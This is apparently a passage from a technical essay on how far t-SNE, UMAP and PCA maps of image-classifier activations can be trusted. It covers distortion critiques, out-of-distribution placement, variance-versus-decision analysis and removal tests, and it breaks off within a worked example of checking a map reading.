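Some critics want researchers to stop using these maps even for exploration. The best-known case against them comes from biology, where researchers map cells by the activity of thousands of genes. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. Two lists of 30 have a Jaccard distance of 0.7 when they share about 14 cells, so the maps lost more than half of a cell's neighbours on average, similar to what de Bodt and colleagues found.

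Their examples of misleading gaps are more worrying. They used two methods to merge cell measurements from two laboratory techniques. In the full data, both methods mixed the two sets of cells to a similar degree. On the UMAP maps, one method appeared to mix them well and the other to leave them apart. A researcher choosing between the methods by eye would have seen a large difference that hardly existed in the data.

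Chari and Pachter also built a neural network that arranged cells in the shape of an elephant while trying to preserve distances. The elephant kept the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that the shapes on t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary and that the maps are "counter-productive" for exploring biological data.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores but argued that they don't measure what the maps are meant to show. Both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. The team added other measures, including how well a dot's ten nearest neighbours on the map predict its cell type.

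| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type correctly predicted from neighbours on the map | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Original neighbours still nearby on the map | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

So t-SNE and UMAP often replace a cell's exact neighbours, but usually with other cells of the same type. This convincingly answers the claim that the maps are no better than an elephant. Lause and colleagues addressed only that claim, and their reply doesn't rebut the examples of misleading gaps. The cell types came from clustering the same data, which might favour methods that show clusters, so the team also simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusions. This problem is smaller for image classifiers, because people usually assign the class labels for photographs.

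The silhouette scores were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full data. Lause and colleagues took this as a sign that distances in the full data are unreliable because it has so many dimensions, so preserving them may be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues would call the same increase exaggeration. Either reading can be right, depending on whether the variation that t-SNE ignores is noise, and the higher score alone isn't enough to tell.

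Both sides accept that flat maps distort distances, and both advise against using map coordinates for later calculations. They disagree about whether a distorted map is a good place to start. Chari and Pachter argue that a user exploring a map has no way to separate the quirks of the method from the structure of the data. Lause and colleagues accept hypotheses drawn from a map as long as someone then tests them in the full data.

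De Bodt and colleagues also defend the maps, comparing them to microscopes and telescopes that reveal things nobody was looking for. In their own work, maps of research abstracts revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. They point out that clustering algorithms get less criticism, even though sorting every point into one of a few groups arguably distorts the data more. They have a stake in the debate, since their team includes Kobak, who also co-wrote the reply to Chari and Pachter, and the creator of UMAP. But others can check the finding about retracted papers without trusting the map.

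Biologists often run a clustering algorithm and then draw a map to confirm the clusters. Chari and Pachter also point out that common software uses the same list of nearest neighbours for both steps, so the map will tend to agree with the clusters even if the list describes the data poorly. The same would be true if a researcher clustered an image classifier's activations and then coloured a UMAP map by cluster.

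## Where does the map put ambiguous images and images unlike the training data?

t-SNE gives every image a position, whether or not a sensible one exists. A photograph that could show a cat or a dog gets a dot, and so does a close-up of woven cloth shown to a network that has only learned animals and vehicles. These dots often end up in or beside an ordinary cluster, where they look no different from the rest.

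### Freezing the map and adding one image

To see where t-SNE would put a slightly different image, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, froze all the dots on a finished map, added one new image and found the best place for it. The best place is the position $y$ with the lowest loss:

$$L(y) = 2\sum_i p_i \log\left(1+\lVert y-y_i\rVert^2\right) + \log\left(Z + 2\sum_i \frac{1}{1+\lVert y-y_i\rVert^2}\right)$$

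Here $p_i$ is the symmetric neighbour probability between the new image and image $i$, $y_i$ is the frozen position of image $i$, and $Z$ is the sum of the similarities between the frozen dots. The first term pulls the new dot towards its neighbours, and the second pushes it away from crowded areas. Since $y$ has only two coordinates, we can picture the loss as a surface over the map, with valleys where the dot could settle.

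This method assumes that adding one image would hardly move the others. That is usually reasonable with thousands of images, but when Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the average of a high-dimensional dataset, it destroyed the clusters.

*SemCSE-Multi* (2025) uses the same step to add new items to a finished map of scientific texts. Each new dot starts at the average map position of the item's five nearest neighbours, then moves to reduce the map's loss. If those neighbours belong to two clusters, the dot starts between them and may settle in a local minimum instead of the position with the lowest loss.

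### Why an ambiguous image jumps

Liu and colleagues moved a new point smoothly from one group of data to another as $t$ went from 0 to 1. Its dot on the map jumped from one cluster to the other between $t = 0.47$ and $t = 0.48$, rather than crossing the gap gradually.

A small calculation explains the jump. Treat two clusters, A and B, as single points 10 units apart on the map. Suppose the new image gives a share $s$ of its neighbour probability to A and the rest to B. If we ignore repulsion, the cost of putting its dot between them, at a distance $y$ from A, is proportional to

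$$s\log(1+y^2) + (1-s)\log\left(1+(10-y)^2\right)$$

| Share for A | Cost at A | Cost halfway | Cost at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 2.22 | 3.26 | 2.40 |
| 0.50 | 2.31 | 3.26 | 2.31 |
| 0.48 | 2.40 | 3.26 | 2.22 |

Of the three positions, halfway between the clusters gives the highest loss, even for an image whose neighbours are split equally between them. The logarithm in the loss grows slowly at large distances, so the loss is lower when the dot is right beside half of its neighbours than when it is moderately far from all of them. When the share of neighbours in A drops below one half, the best position switches from A to the other cluster. Repulsion would push the dot towards the edge of the cluster, but the loss would still have a local minimum near each cluster.

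With SNE's Gaussian, the loss would be $s y^2 + (1-s)(10-y)^2$, which has a single minimum at $y = 10(1-s)$, so the dot would move gradually from 4.8 to 5.0 to 5.2. The heavy tail that makes room on a t-SNE map therefore also pushes ambiguous images out of the gaps between clusters.

t-SNE can place an image that is almost as close to the dogs as to the cats among the cats, with no sign of the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity. It can exaggerate gaps, as can the fact that t-SNE is unaffected by a constant added to all the squared distances.

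Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, found a related result for the limit of infinitely many points. In the simplest case, where the data and the map are both one-dimensional, exactly one smooth layout has the lowest possible loss, but infinitely many layouts with cuts in them have the same loss. So t-SNE may cut continuous data without increasing the loss, and the loss doesn't determine where the cut should be. With SNE, by contrast, the attraction grows with the square of the stretching, which strongly discourages abrupt changes.

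### The route can matter too

In practice, the software only moves a dot downhill, so the dot can stay in a valley that is no longer the deepest. In the example with two clusters, a dot that starts at A would stay there until A's share fell to about 0.18, when the valley at A disappears. A dot that starts at B would stay there until A's share rose to about 0.82. Between those two shares, the dot's position depends on where it started.

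In *Understanding Differentiable Embeddings Through Differential and Integral Geometry*, Zhang and Mueller (2026) observed such jumps with pictures of clothing. They blended a picture of trousers into one of a trainer, pixel by pixel, and placed each intermediate picture on a frozen t-SNE map. The dot jumped across the gap between the two clusters. They then tested five pairs of well-separated classes, with three random seeds each. The valley under the dot flattened out almost completely in all 30 runs with t-SNE and UMAP, but never with metric MDS, which tries to preserve distances. A pair of overlapping classes gave the same result, so the flattening comes from the mapping method rather than the choice of classes.

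They also moved points around closed loops in the data. On a t-SNE map, the dot could end away from where it started, even though the point had returned. This also happened with photographs of a rotating object. It can't happen with a neural network that computes map positions directly from the data, because the same input always gives the same position. Parametric t-SNE would share this advantage, although a network can still put an unfamiliar image in a misleading place.

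### False fragments and the choice of perplexity

The second fault that Liu and colleagues describe is a fracture-inducing discontinuity, which breaks a continuous group into small false clusters, mainly at low perplexity. With a perplexity of 5, only a handful of neighbours pull on each dot, so the loss landscape has many small valleys, and a slight change to an image can move its dot from one to the next. At a higher perplexity, many neighbours pull on each dot, and the valleys tend to merge.

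Calder and colleagues also found fine fragments in their limit. When the data have more dimensions than the map, as they nearly always do, the limiting problem has no best layout because fine structure develops. They restored a best layout by making the attraction somewhat stronger.

To find dots affected by this fault, Liu and colleagues measure how flat the valley under each dot is. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the dot's position. Its two eigenvalues give the curvature of the valley in its flattest and steepest directions, and the singularity score is

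$$\text{singularity score} = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(H)}$$

Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.01. A small change to the image puts a small extra force on its dot, which moves by that force divided by the curvature. The same force therefore moves the dot 400 times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one. The score here is 100, a sign that the dot's exact position means little.

The scores can also guide the choice of perplexity. A researcher draws maps at several perplexities and plots the size of the high singularity scores against perplexity. These scores typically drop steeply at first and then level off. Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity near the bend, where most of the false fragments should have gone and a further increase helps little. This is more principled than keeping the map that looks best, but a perplexity that removes false fragments may still leave ambiguous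 images deep inside clusters.

Zhang and Mueller note that singularity scores from t-SNE and UMAP aren't directly comparable, because multiplying the whole loss by 10 would divide every score by 10 without changing the map. They also note that the score doesn't show in which direction an image would have to change for its dot to move unpredictably.

More importantly, the score can miss a jump between clusters. In the two-cluster example, the valley at A has a curvature of about 1 when A's share is exactly one half, so the score is also about 1. That value is unremarkable, even though the best position is about to move by 10 units. Zhang and Mueller proved that, in general, measures based on local curvature show nothing unusual when the best position switches between two well-formed valleys.

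In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) present another way to look for fragments. Their software package flags neighbourhoods whose members are close together in the data but far apart on the map. It also draws an ellipse at each dot to show how strongly the map stretches distances there, and in which direction. They developed it for t-SNE and UMAP maps of biological cells, but the calculation doesn't depend on the mapping method.

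### Textures among the deer and trucks

An image that belongs to none of a classifier's classes is the more serious problem. Liu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and collected its activations for 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 pictures of textures. The textures were out-of-distribution because the network had not been trained on them. They mapped the activations for all 3,000 images with t-SNE at a perplexity of 100.

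Some of the textures landed inside the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. Without their separate colours, these textures would have looked like ordinary members of those classes. Ordinary misclassified images can also sit inside the wrong cluster, but they have a correct cluster elsewhere on the map, while the textures belonged to none of the classes.

Liu and colleagues tried to find them with a perturbation score. They change an image's activation vector $x_i$ by a moderate amount $\lambda$ in several directions $e$, find the best new position each time with all the other dots frozen, and record the largest move:

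$$\text{perturbation score}_i = \max_{e}\ \lVert f(x_i + \lambda e) - f(x_i)\rVert$$

The function $f$ gives an image's best position on the frozen map. A typical truck should stay among the trucks after a moderate change, but an image that was barely placed there may jump to another cluster, which gives it a high score.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate textures from CIFAR-10 images. It is the probability that a randomly chosen texture has a higher score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

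| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perturbation score | 0.75 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.698 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.410 |

The figure for the perturbation score is an average over three selected clusters. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the familiar data and flags anything outside it, did worse than guessing here.

An AUROC of 0.75 is useful but far from reliable. In a cluster of 200 trucks and 20 textures, if both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch 16 of the textures would also flag about 90 of the trucks. The score can help someone shortlist images to check, but it can't clean up a map automatically. The lead over kernel PCA is also small for a test with one network and one kind of unfamiliar image. Textures that end up inside a cluster are presumably harder to detect than most, so all three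 figures may underestimate how well these methods do on unfamiliar images in general.

The perturbation score takes a lot of computation. Every direction requires new neighbour probabilities and a new search for the best position, so testing six directions for 3,000 images would take 18,000 searches. The searches don't depend on one another, so a computer can run many at once, or a researcher can score only the dots in a cluster of interest. The singularity score takes much less computation because it needs just one 2 × 2 matrix per image and no new search.

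### How far away can t-SNE put an outlier?

Some unfamiliar images have activations far from all the others. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can isolate such an image's dot only to a limited extent, however far away its activations are, so the map may not set these images apart as clearly as one would hope.

They measure isolation by the widest empty strip that separates one dot from all the rest. The outlier number $\alpha$ is the width of this strip divided by the diameter of the rest of the map (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). If the other dots span 50 units and the strip is 100 units wide, $\alpha$ is 2. They prove that for a large number of images, $\alpha$ on a finished t-SNE map can't exceed about 3.27, whatever the data and the perplexity.

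This happens because each image's symmetric neighbour probabilities add up to at least $1/(2n)$, however far away the other images are, so other dots always pull an outlier's dot back towards them.

Suppose an outlier's dot is at a distance $\gamma$ from the others, which have a diameter of $\beta$. The repulsion depends on the sum of its similarities $q$ on the map, which is at most roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\beta^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

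This shrinks as the dot moves away, but the sum of its probabilities $p$ stays at $1/(2n)$ or more. If we treat all the other dots as about equally far away and in the same direction, attraction exceeds repulsion once $1+\gamma^2$ exceeds $2(1+\beta^2)$. On a large map, that happens at about 1.4 diameters. The full proof allows for differences in distance and direction, which raises the limit to 3.27.

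Actual t-SNE maps don't come close to this limit. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, $\alpha$ seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up surrounded by other dots. When they added 1,100 distant outliers to 2,225 news articles, the clusters for the five news topics stayed as clear as before. t-SNE fitted the outliers into the layout, usually at the edges of clusters, while UMAP often put them deep inside.

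### Does PCA keep unfamiliar images visible?

A PCA map has no such limit, because an image far out along one of its axes appears just as far out on the map. Bergam and colleagues compared the two methods on 5,050 financial records with 30 columns of data each, including 50 fraudulent records. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the others, but t-SNE mixed them in.

Large outliers contribute a lot of variance, so they can determine the principal components. When 100 outliers were added to two artificial groups, the outliers dominated the PCA map and the groups were hard to see. A researcher can avoid this by computing the components from training images only and projecting the unfamiliar images onto them.

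For image classifiers, there is a further difficulty, since unfamiliar images needn't be far out along the main components. In the earlier example with three neurons, the map gave no sign that the image with activations (5, 0, 9) was unusual. The distance that the projection removes is called the reconstruction error. If the columns of $U$ are the principal components that were kept, $z$ is the image's activation vector and $\mu$ is the average for the training images, the error is

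$$e = \lVert UU^{\top}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu)\rVert$$

The image with activations (5, 0, 9) has an error of 8, so it would stand out in a list of errors even though it doesn't stand out on the map.

The result for the fraud data doesn't carry over directly to classifiers. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) build on an earlier finding that this error alone separates familiar and unfamiliar images poorly in the penultimate layer, even with many more than two components. They suggest that no flat subspace fits the familiar activations closely enough while excluding the unfamiliar ones.

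Their remedy is to transform the activations before running PCA. The simpler version scales each activation vector to unit length. The second version also applies a transformation that approximately preserves which images are close together. Both versions measure the reconstruction error in the transformed space and detected unfamiliar images much better than plain PCA. The second version is an example of kernel PCA, the family of methods that the perturbation score narrowly beat on the textures.

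A simpler alternative is to measure the distance from a new image to its nearest training images in the full activation space. Fang and colleagues note that this works well when the vectors are scaled to unit length and notably worse when they aren't. They started from this result to develop their own method, which needs less computation because it doesn't search through all the training images.

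### Looking for unfamiliar images on a map

A map can still reveal a batch of unfamiliar images. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026), many out-of-distribution images lay apart from the familiar classes on t-SNE and UMAP maps. Others lay close to particular classes, and this was more noticeable with UMAP. Images from datasets that resembled the training data tended to be closer to the known clusters than images from very different datasets.

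The position of unfamiliar images on the map also depends on how many there are. A few hundred similar scans from a faulty camera can be one another's neighbours and form their own cluster. A single odd photograph has only ordinary images as neighbours, so t-SNE will pull it towards them. A separate cluster is therefore a good reason to check what its images have in common, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that every image is familiar.

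To find individual images unlike the training data, it makes more sense to rank images by how far their activations in the layer are from those of the nearest training images, and to use the map afterwards. Colouring each dot by that distance would make a texture stand out even in the middle of the truck cluster, if its activations are unusual. If the texture's activations are nearly the same as a truck's, no map of that layer can separate them.

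## Does the classifier use the differences that the map shows?

A map can be evidence that a difference between images is present in the activations and that a simple method can read it out, but not that the difference affects the classifier's answer. Testing for that effect requires the weights of the later layers or an experiment. For example, images from two hospitals can form separate clusters even if the hospital has no effect on whether the network classifies tissue as tumour or normal. A classifier can also depend on a difference that no map shows.

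### Readable but unused

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted an artificial microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a set of skin-lesion photographs, and trained a VGG-16 network on each version of the data. When the network trained without the lens was tested on images that contained it, the early layers still encoded the lens, but the last few layers filtered it out. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of the melanoma images, the lens accounted for a large share of the variance all the way to the logits. A map of an early layer could therefore group images by lens in both networks, although only the second network used the lens.

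Linear probes did not reliably tell these cases apart. The researchers gradually raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test data from 0.30 to 0.94 by making the lens more common among the melanomas. The probe's score for the lens in the clean network rose to as much as 12% of the total for all 18 concepts, even though the network had not changed. When the lens and melanoma usually occur together, a probe can detect the lens partly by detecting melanoma. The team's own method divides a layer's variance among all the concepts at once and assigns any variance that concepts share to the strongest contributor. Its score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

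A classifier can also depend on activations from which a probe recovers little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them. These tokens may have carried something the network needed for counting that was not yet a count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens at the same positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

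### How much each component adds to a logit

For the penultimate layer, we can calculate which differences matter, because only a weighted sum separates it from the logits. Write $a$ for an image's activation vector, $w_c$ for the weight vector of class $c$ and $b_c$ for its bias, so the logit is $z_c = w_c^{\top}a + b_c$. PCA expresses $a$ as the average vector plus a coordinate $t_j$ along each component $v_j$. Substituting this into the logit gives

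$$z_c - \bar{z}_c = \sum_j t_j\,(w_c^{\top}v_j)$$

The coordinates on two different components are uncorrelated, since $v_j^{\top}Cv_k = \lambda_k v_j^{\top}v_k = 0$. Their variances therefore add up without cross terms:

$$\text{Var}(z_c) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(w_c^{\top}v_j)^2$$

Each component contributes to the variance of a class's logit by its eigenvalue multiplied by the square of its alignment with the class's weight vector, but a PCA map ranks components by eigenvalue alone.

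Suppose one component has a variance of 50 and an alignment of 0.1, and another has a variance of 5 and an alignment of 1. The first contributes $50 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$ to the variance of the logit, and the second contributes $5 \times 1^2 = 5$. If the layer had no other components, the first would carry 91% of the variance in the activations but only 9% of the variance in the logit, so the map would mostly show the component that affects the logit less.

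The network picks the class with the largest logit, so its choice depends on the differences between logits. If the second component has an alignment of 1 with both "cat" and "dog", it raises and lowers the two logits together and has no effect on the choice between them. To measure a component's effect on that choice, the formula should use $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$ instead of $w_c$. The differences between the weight vectors of ten classes span at most nine dimensions, so in a layer of 512 neurons, images can differ in at least 503 dimensions without any effect on the predicted class.

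Neural collapse makes the two rankings more similar, because the final step then uses the same directions that separate the classes in the layer. Networks trained with AdamW may lack this alignment.

The formula also averages over images, which can hide a rare cue. If a cue appears in 1% of the images and raises a logit by 10 in each, it adds only about 1 to the variance, but it may decide the answer for all of those images.

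### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small fully connected network that needed two features equally. Its inputs were lists of 32 digits, each 0 or 1, and it had a separate output for each of two yes-or-no questions. The easy question was whether one particular digit was 1, and the hard one was whether four other particular digits included an odd number of 1s. The network learned to answer both perfectly, including for new lists.

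Yet in *Representation biases*, a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one only around 5%. On a PCA map, the lists formed two clusters that matched the easy feature. The hard feature was not visible on the map and appeared on the third component. As the researchers added easy questions, it moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components. t-SNE showed both features at first, but with four easy questions the hard one would have been difficult to notice without special markers.

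Both features affected the network's answers. The 2024 team took the average difference between activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. A large enough multiple reversed the network's answer about that feature for every list without changing its answer about the other feature. A much smaller change was enough to reverse the answer about the hard feature. When the team kept only the first two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components.

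Part of the gap in variance comes from the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the examples also had less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the network was again perfectly accurate on both.

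The results for images were less uniform. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to name the colour, texture and shape of an object in artificial pictures. In plain convolutional networks, colour accounted for the most variance and was learned first. In ResNets, shape accounted for the most, although it was learned last. When each picture had three objects and some questions were about how they were related, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both kinds of network. These differences were weaker in the penultimate layer than in the pooling layer before it, and in the three-object task they almost disappeared there. The ratio of 50 to 5 therefore shows what can happen, but it is a poor estimate for any particular image classifier.

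A feature's variance may still be a rough guide to its importance in ordinary networks. The 2024 paper cites work by Fel and others on ResNets trained on ImageNet, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the decisions, though complex ones also contributed. "Bias" may not even be the right word, since the extra variance has real effects. The 2024 team trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues accept this point in the 2025 paper, but their main concern is the bias in what researchers conclude from such activations.

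### Plots that show the decision

If the question is about decisions, it makes sense to choose the axes of the plot from the weights. For three classes A, B and C, two numbers are enough:

$$x = z_A - z_B = (w_A - w_B)^{\top}a + b_A - b_B$$
$$y = z_A - z_C = (w_A - w_C)^{\top}a + b_A - b_C$$

The difference between the scores for B and C follows from $x$ and $y$, because $z_B - z_C = y - x$. A plot of $y$ against $x$ therefore shows every decision among the three classes exactly, with straight lines as boundaries. The network predicts A where $x$ and $y$ are both positive. For an image at (2, −1), the score for A is 2 higher than the score for B but 1 lower than the score for C, so the network predicts C.

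Such a plot distorts distances if the two weight differences have unequal lengths or don't meet at a right angle. The plots that Müller and colleagues used to study label smoothing avoid this by using perpendicular axes. To include the biases, they treat each bias as one more weight and append a 1 to every activation vector. They also explain why images gather near the weight vectors:

$$\lVert a - w_c\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 - 2\,w_c^{\top}a + \lVert w_c\rVert^2$$

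The first term is the same for every class. If the weight vectors are about equally long, the largest logit belongs to the class whose weight vector is nearest to the activation, so each weight vector acts as a template. In a network trained with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, the training images of one class form a tight cluster, and its validation images spread from that cluster towards the centre of the plot. The network's predictions are less confident for images near the centre.

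Adding a fourth class would require a third dimension. With 1,000 classes there are about 166 million sets of three, so starting with classes that the network often confuses makes sense. The plot also gives a position to images that the network assigns to a class outside the three.

For two classes, one axis shows the whole decision. A good choice for the other axis is the first principal component of the activations after removing the decision direction. If a pathology classifier's images split by hospital only along this second axis, the final step doesn't use that split to choose between tumour and normal tissue.

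A split along the decision axis is harder to interpret. If photographs of water birds and land birds lie on opposite sides, the cause could be the birds or the backgrounds. The network may have combined both into one direction by the penultimate layer, so separating their effects requires an experiment.

### Removing a direction from the activations

One experiment is to remove a direction and see what happens to the answer. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation vector, then

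$$a' = a - \left((a-\bar{a})^{\top}u\right)u$$

sets every image to the average along $u$ and leaves everything else unchanged. In the penultimate layer, this changes the logit of class $c$ by $-\left((a-\bar{a})^{\top}u\right)(w_c^{\top}u)$. In the example with variances of 50 and 5, a typical image is about 7.1 from the average on the first component and 2.2 on the second. Removing the first changes the logit by about 0.7, and removing the second changes it by about 2.2.

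Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, used a version of this on Waterbirds, where most training birds appear against the matching background. They split a trained ResNet-18's last activations before the classifier into ten directions per class, without using background labels. To find suspicious directions, they calculated how the activations for each misclassified image would have to change to correct the answer. If the network relies on water, the correction should add water when a water bird was called a land bird, since the image already shows a water bird, and remove water when a land bird was called a water bird.

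About four directions per network passed the team's threshold. The image patches that activated them most showed, for example, bamboo for land birds and waves for water birds. The team then removed those directions and rescaled each activation vector to its original length. They did the same with blond and non-blond people in CelebA photographs, using a ResNet-50.

| Data and directions removed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
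|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, none | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds, suspicious ones | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds, random ones | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, none | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA, suspicious ones | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA, random ones | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the network used the background, because removing the suspicious directions improved accuracy on the worst group, while removing the same number of random directions did not. An improvement in overall accuracy alone would have been weak evidence, because removing the random directions raised it by almost three points.

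The CelebA result is weaker. The random removals varied so much between runs, with a reported error of 17.9 points, that the comparison is not very informative. Removing a direction can also show that it matters without showing what it represents. The suspicious directions correlated only weakly with gender, the cue the researchers had expected to find, and the patches for these directions suggested hair length and shape instead.

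### Changing the image

The other approach is to change one property of the input images and measure the effect on accuracy. To show what an existing network uses, the test has to keep its weights fixed. Rauber and colleagues applied an edge filter to images of house numbers, but they retrained the networks afterwards.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested a well-known claim that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture. The claim came from tests of which object a network would name when a picture combined the shape of one with the texture of another. They object that a network may prefer the more conspicuous cue in such a conflict without depending on it in ordinary pictures. They suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories, reducing texture with a smoothing filter and disrupting shape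 by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. The figures below show accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | Texture suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | not listed | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | not listed | 65% |
| People | not listed | 76% |

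The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. This dependence comes largely from its training, since the same architecture did much better with modern training.

By the team's measures, though, shuffling the pieces was the stronger treatment. It left less than a fifth of the shape, while the smoothing filter left about half of the texture. Shuffling also creates edges that no natural photograph contains, and a network might fail because of those. People did much better with the same pictures, so most of the objects were still recognisable, but the new edges could still have caused the network to fail.

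### Following a cue through the layers

Wang and Lu (2026) combined both approaches in *Inference Dynamics*. They paired each picture with a copy in which they had removed or replaced one cue, such as the background behind a bird, and kept the pairs in which this change clearly lowered the logit of the predicted class. Then they ran the original picture through the network up to some layer, replaced the activations at the cue's positions with those from the copy, and ran the remaining layers. If the logit is 8 with the cue and 5 without it, and the swap lowers it from 8 to 5.5, the swap has removed $2.5/3$, or 83%, of the cue's effect.

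They did this for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a collection in which both the background and a second object can indicate the type of car. In early layers, the swap undid most of the effect. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, it stopped working deeper in the network, typically 57% to 66% of the way through. By then, the cue had also affected activations at other positions. In most pairs, the swap kept working for a while after this spread began.

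An effect that has spread in this way is hard to find on a late-layer map. Most people plot the average over positions, which still reflects the background even if they mask out the background positions before averaging. Comparing the picture with its altered copy avoids this problem because it measures the cue's total effect, wherever it ends up.

### How removing a direction can mislead

A removal test is reliable only if the direction it removes represents the concept and little else. Researchers often take this direction from a linear probe. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that if the concept and the class label are correlated, the probe tends to use features of the class as well. They proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy, because adding the class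 features gives the probe a wider margin between examples with and without the concept.

Consider a layer with two neurons centred on zero. The first carries the class, the second carries the background, and the classifier looks only at the sign of the first. A probe for the background learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). For an image with activations (1, 2), the projection onto this direction is $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, and removing it leaves

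$$(1,\,2) - 2.2 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (-0.32,\,0.24)$$

The first number has changed sign, so the classifier gives a different answer. A researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using the background. Kumar and colleagues found that the damage to text classifiers grew with the correlation, and that repeated removals eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Removing random directions is a useful control for the general effect of removal, but it doesn't detect this error. It is more informative to repeat the test on a network trained without the correlation, like the skin-lesion network whose training images didn't show the lens.

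Interventions can also create activations that no real image would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But a later neuron that computes $\max(0,\, a_1 + a_2 - 1.5)$ outputs 0 everywhere on the disc and 0.5 at (1, 1). The classifier's answer may then change because of a neuron that real images never activate.

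How often this happens seems to depend on the model and the method. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found that in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task. The distance between altered and natural activations was a poor indicator of the problem. An image classifier has no neurons to switch on after its penultimate layer, so this concern applies only to earlier layers.

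If removing a direction changes nothing, the result is also ambiguous. The network may not use that direction, or another direction may carry the same information and be enough by itself. Conversely, a strong push along one direction can overwhelm the other features and make the one under test look like the only cause, as Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper.

They add that researchers usually use PCA, clustering or regression to choose what to test, and so test the differences that carry the most variance. In their small network, someone who started from the PCA map would have tested the easy feature, confirmed that the network used it, and had no reason to look for the other one.

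## How can a reading of the map be checked?

To check a reading, a researcher decides which results would prove it wrong and then looks for them, mostly in the activations themselves. In an invented example, a researcher maps the penultimate layer of a ten-class image classifier with t-SNE at a perplexity of 30, using 5,000 test images, 500 from each class. The ships form two visual clusters, of 300 and 200 images. In the few pictures the researcher opens, the larger cluster seems to show ships on the open sea and the smaller one ships in harbour.

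On this reading, the ships form two groups in the layer, and the setting explains the groups. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, so they need separate tests.

### Redrawing the map

The researcher colours the 300 ships in one cluster orange and the 200 in the other blue, and keeps those colours on every later map. Otherwise, if a second map also showed two ship clusters, the researcher couldn't tell whether they contained the same ships as before.

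The next check is to run t-SNE ten times from random starting positions, with further runs at perplexities of 10 and 100. Random starts are more informative than a PCA start, which produces nearly the same layout every time. If orange and blue mix in most runs, or the ships split along a different line each time, the first claim fails. If the split appears only at a perplexity of 10, it is probably one of the false fragments that low perplexities produce.

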